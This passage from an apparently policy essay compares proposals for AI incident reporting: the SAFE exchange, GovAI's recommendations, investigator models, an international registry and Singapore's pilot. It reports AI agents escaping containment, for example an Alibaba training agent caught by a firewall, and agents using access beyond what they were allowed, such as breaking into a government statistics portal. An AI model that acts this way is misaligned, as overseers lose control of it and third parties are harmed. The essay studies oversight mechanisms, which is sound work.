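
The Linux Foundation promises that no single company or part of the industry would control SAFE's findings. SAFE's governing body would represent the various groups with an interest in AI. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers", which should reassure companies that fear penalties. This limit also means that no public official would have a say if the exchange decided to keep a warning private.

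Nvidia's role is awkward because it sells chips to many of the companies whose incidents SAFE would analyse. Weatherford also said Nvidia was trying to "get ahead of the conversation" about regulating AI. That isn't improper, but a company that hopes to influence the law has an interest in making voluntary reporting look sufficient. The Linux Foundation is a more neutral host, though it depends heavily on technology companies' money.

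Accascina worries more about who gets to define an AI incident. He compares SAFE with the private system that coordinates internet names and addresses. The US government proposed that system in 1998, and he thinks it gained international legitimacy only in 2016, when the government gave up its special role. He wants bodies such as the OECD and the United Nations to help write SAFE's categories and distribute its anonymised lessons, without having a veto or seeing the confidential reports.

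Supporters of SAFE could reply that bringing in international organisations would slow everything down. Accascina agrees that industry builds faster and doesn't want industry to wait, but he argues that opening the process early has little downside. That seems right, at least for definitions, because changing SAFE's categories will be harder once hundreds of companies use them. Derivatives regulators, for example, spent years correcting data that banks had reported in incompatible ways.

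In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a request for comments, so SAFE's governance could change.

### Evidence that a plaintiff could demand

SAFE offers companies no legal protection for what they report, and the draft expressly preserves the legal rights of regulators and affected parties. *Flight recorders without immunity*, from the newsletter of the software company TinyFish, argues that plaintiffs could demand the detailed records that members preserve for SAFE.

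Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. That is weak evidence, since the developers with the most to lose had not joined. A stronger reply is that American companies generally have to keep relevant records once they expect a lawsuit. SAFE would therefore create less extra evidence after a serious breach than TinyFish suggests, though it would create more after a near miss, when nobody expects to be sued.

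The report itself is a bigger problem than the logs. Once CISA's 2022 act takes effect, a plaintiff won't be able to obtain a report that a company files with CISA. If the company sent the same account to SAFE, a plaintiff could probably get that copy through a court order. SAFE's members can promise each other confidentiality, but only legislation can make that protection binding on a court or on a customer whose data an agent has stolen.

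SAFE would be most useful for near misses. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that the usual channels for reporting software flaws don't suit agents. When an agent uses access it shouldn't have found, there may be no flaw to catalogue or patch. Krell thinks other companies would learn most from agents that test a boundary and fail to get past it. Cautious company lawyers can also withhold these incidents with the least risk.

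### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI proposes changing the law to address some of this. In its brief, Zaheed Kara starts by observing that the public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, companies that AI agents had breached, and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already required developers to report incidents.

Justin Philip Flores gives another example in his comment on Accascina's article. A cloud firewall detected an escape by an agent that Alibaba was training. The team at first assumed it was an ordinary security incident, and identified its own agent as the cause only after matching the firewall's timestamps with its training records. It then described the escape briefly in a long research paper, which the press did not notice for months.

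Kara's recommendations on preserving data and tracing agents support each other. The Alibaba team needed both the firewall's records and its own to find the cause, and an outside investigator would also need both.

The Frontier Model Forum would object to Kara's proposal that companies report near misses. It argues that broad definitions hide serious warnings among trivial ones, and that companies interpret vague definitions differently. It also warns that those who receive the reports may not be able to act on them. This is a good point, since New York's office hired its first full-time employee only in September. But voluntary sharing, which the Forum prefers, had been running for over a year when the agents broke out. A narrow duty to report near misses in which an agent crossed a technical boundary would avoid many of the trivial reports.

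Flores doubts that lawmakers would grant immunity, but this objection applies less to the trial of legal protection that Kara recommends. Legislators could limit a trial to certain incidents and let it expire, so it should be easier to defend than a permanent exemption. A trial could also produce the evidence that the INPO case never did, if officials compared both the number and the content of reports from before and during the trial.

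### Who should investigate?

How independent GovAI's proposed investigations would be depends largely on who appoints the investigators and decides what they may see. There are at least four ways to arrange this:

1. **The developer invites them.** OpenAI did this with METR and Redwood, and left its earlier warnings outside the agreed scope.
2. **The developer hires them from a licensed list.** The FRONTIER Act would allow this, but the assessors would still want the developer's business.
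3. **The regulator appoints them.** The European Commission can do this, but the developer knows that the findings may support a fine.
4. **A separate public body investigates.** The National Transportation Safety Board does this for American aviation. It can demand evidence but can't fine anyone.

The fourth is probably the best model for finding causes, because the investigator doesn't depend on the company for access or business. American law also keeps the Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, although the facts its staff collect can often be used. An AI version could publish an account of the postponed repair in the invented case without giving a plaintiff an official finding of fault to use in court.

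The main objection is that a new body would struggle to find staff. People who understand how frontier developers train models mostly work for those developers. The Board faces a similar shortage of specialists in particular aircraft, so it lets manufacturers and airlines help gather facts but keeps them out of its final analysis. An AI investigator could get help from OpenAI's engineers on the same terms. It would need enough experts of its own to notice when those engineers left something out, and omissions are harder to spot when even the developer doesn't fully understand how its model behaves.

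Critics could also object that a permanent body would have too little to do because serious AI incidents are still rare, though the incidents of 2026 make this less convincing. A small team could begin inside an existing agency, provided its staff didn't report to the people who impose penalties.

Someone also has to decide which near misses deserve an investigation, often before anyone knows how serious they are. The OpenAI team's observation in May looked minor at the time. An investigator should therefore be able to open a case later, which would require the developer to have kept the records. Preserving data from every near miss is expensive and raises privacy problems, but it costs much less than investigating each one.

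### What rivals and researchers should see

An investigation helps other developers only if they learn the results, but they don't need the full file.

In the invented case, the tiered design by Kolt and colleagues would let the government read the manager's emails. The three companies with the same faulty software would receive a description of the trick, and outside experts could study how the safeguards failed. Rivals might work out which developer had filed the report, but this would matter less if they never saw the emails.

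One weakness is that readers can compare their versions of a report. An expert who also advises a developer could combine the expert's and the developer's versions and learn more than either was supposed to reveal. A custodian could reduce this risk by checking for conflicts of interest and letting experts read sensitive files only on the custodian's computers. Some researchers would refuse those terms if the custodian could also stop them from publishing their conclusions.

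Researchers also discover problems, and they often have trouble reporting them. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* explains that even experienced researchers may not know where to report a flaw. Organisations ask for different information, and telling one developer doesn't alert the others, so many jailbreaks end up on social media.

SAFE would admit independent researchers as participants. A shared channel could send one report to every developer whose model might have the same weakness, but it would also send working attack instructions to more people before anyone had a fix. To reduce this danger, the channel could start with a short description and give the details only to developers that confirm they are affected.

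### An international registry

In an open letter on 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of incidents. According to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, the signatories want developers to report every security incident in which a model escapes containment, and want the registry to become public eventually.

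This proposal would give researchers and affected organisations more information than any of the industry schemes do. A delay before publication would allow time for repairs, though some attack methods might stay dangerous for years. More seriously, an international body can't make an American company report unless the United States agrees. In September, the White House chose a voluntary accord with the largest developers instead.

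European officials aren't convinced they need a new body either. Henna Virkkunen told Reuters that the AI Act is enough to deal with rogue AI systems, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. But lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers unreleased models, and the AI Office has no duty to share what it learns with countries outside the EU.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than a threat to humanity's existence. He may be right, but that is hardly an argument against a registry, since aviation's reporting systems deal almost entirely with ordinary failures.

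Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, has floated a more powerful "technology stability board" that would both receive incident reports and regulate how developers test and release models. Combining these roles would let the board act quickly on a report. It would also recreate the problem that led the FAA to hand its reports to NASA, because developers would be reporting their own incidents to the body that decides whether they may release their next model.

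### Singapore's pilot and foreign governments

At an online meeting of leaders from 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed starting much smaller, with a pilot. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that interested countries and other parties would first agree on categories of incident and on what to share, then work out how to collect and exchange the information securely.

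Wong pointed out that most information about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see serious failures and near misses. Existing laws may not require anyone to report these events. The pilot could therefore begin with what participants know firsthand, without waiting for a developer's permission. A government in Australia's position could tell the other participants how an agent got into its statistics portal and how long OpenAI took to disclose it.

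It couldn't show the participants what had happened inside OpenAI. They would need the developers' own reports for that, and the law often prevents authorities from sending those abroad. California's statute doesn't list foreign governments as permitted recipients, and the European Commission needs a confidentiality arrangement before it can share reports with them.

Developers have good reason to want such limits, because a shared report is only as secure as the least careful government that has a copy, and some governments might use a description of a new attack to carry one out. The participants could exchange short summaries and leave the full reports with the authority that received them. A country whose hospitals or power stations faced the same danger could then ask that authority for more detail.

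The obvious criticism of the pilot is that it is voluntary, so the countries and companies with the most important information will stay away. Wong replies that a small trial would reveal the practical problems and build confidence before countries attempt anything larger. That seems reasonable for agreeing on categories and testing secure channels, but a trial wouldn't show whether a reluctant government would share a report that embarrassed one of its own companies.

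The United States will strongly influence what other countries learn, because most leading developers are American. CNA reports that until 11 October the Trump administration blocked American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety tests. Washington could raise the same objections to sending incident reports abroad.

Giving foreign testers access can also reveal incidents that nobody has reported. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the British institute announced in early August that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" aimed at real people and organisations. The few countries with testers this skilled depend less on what developers choose to report.
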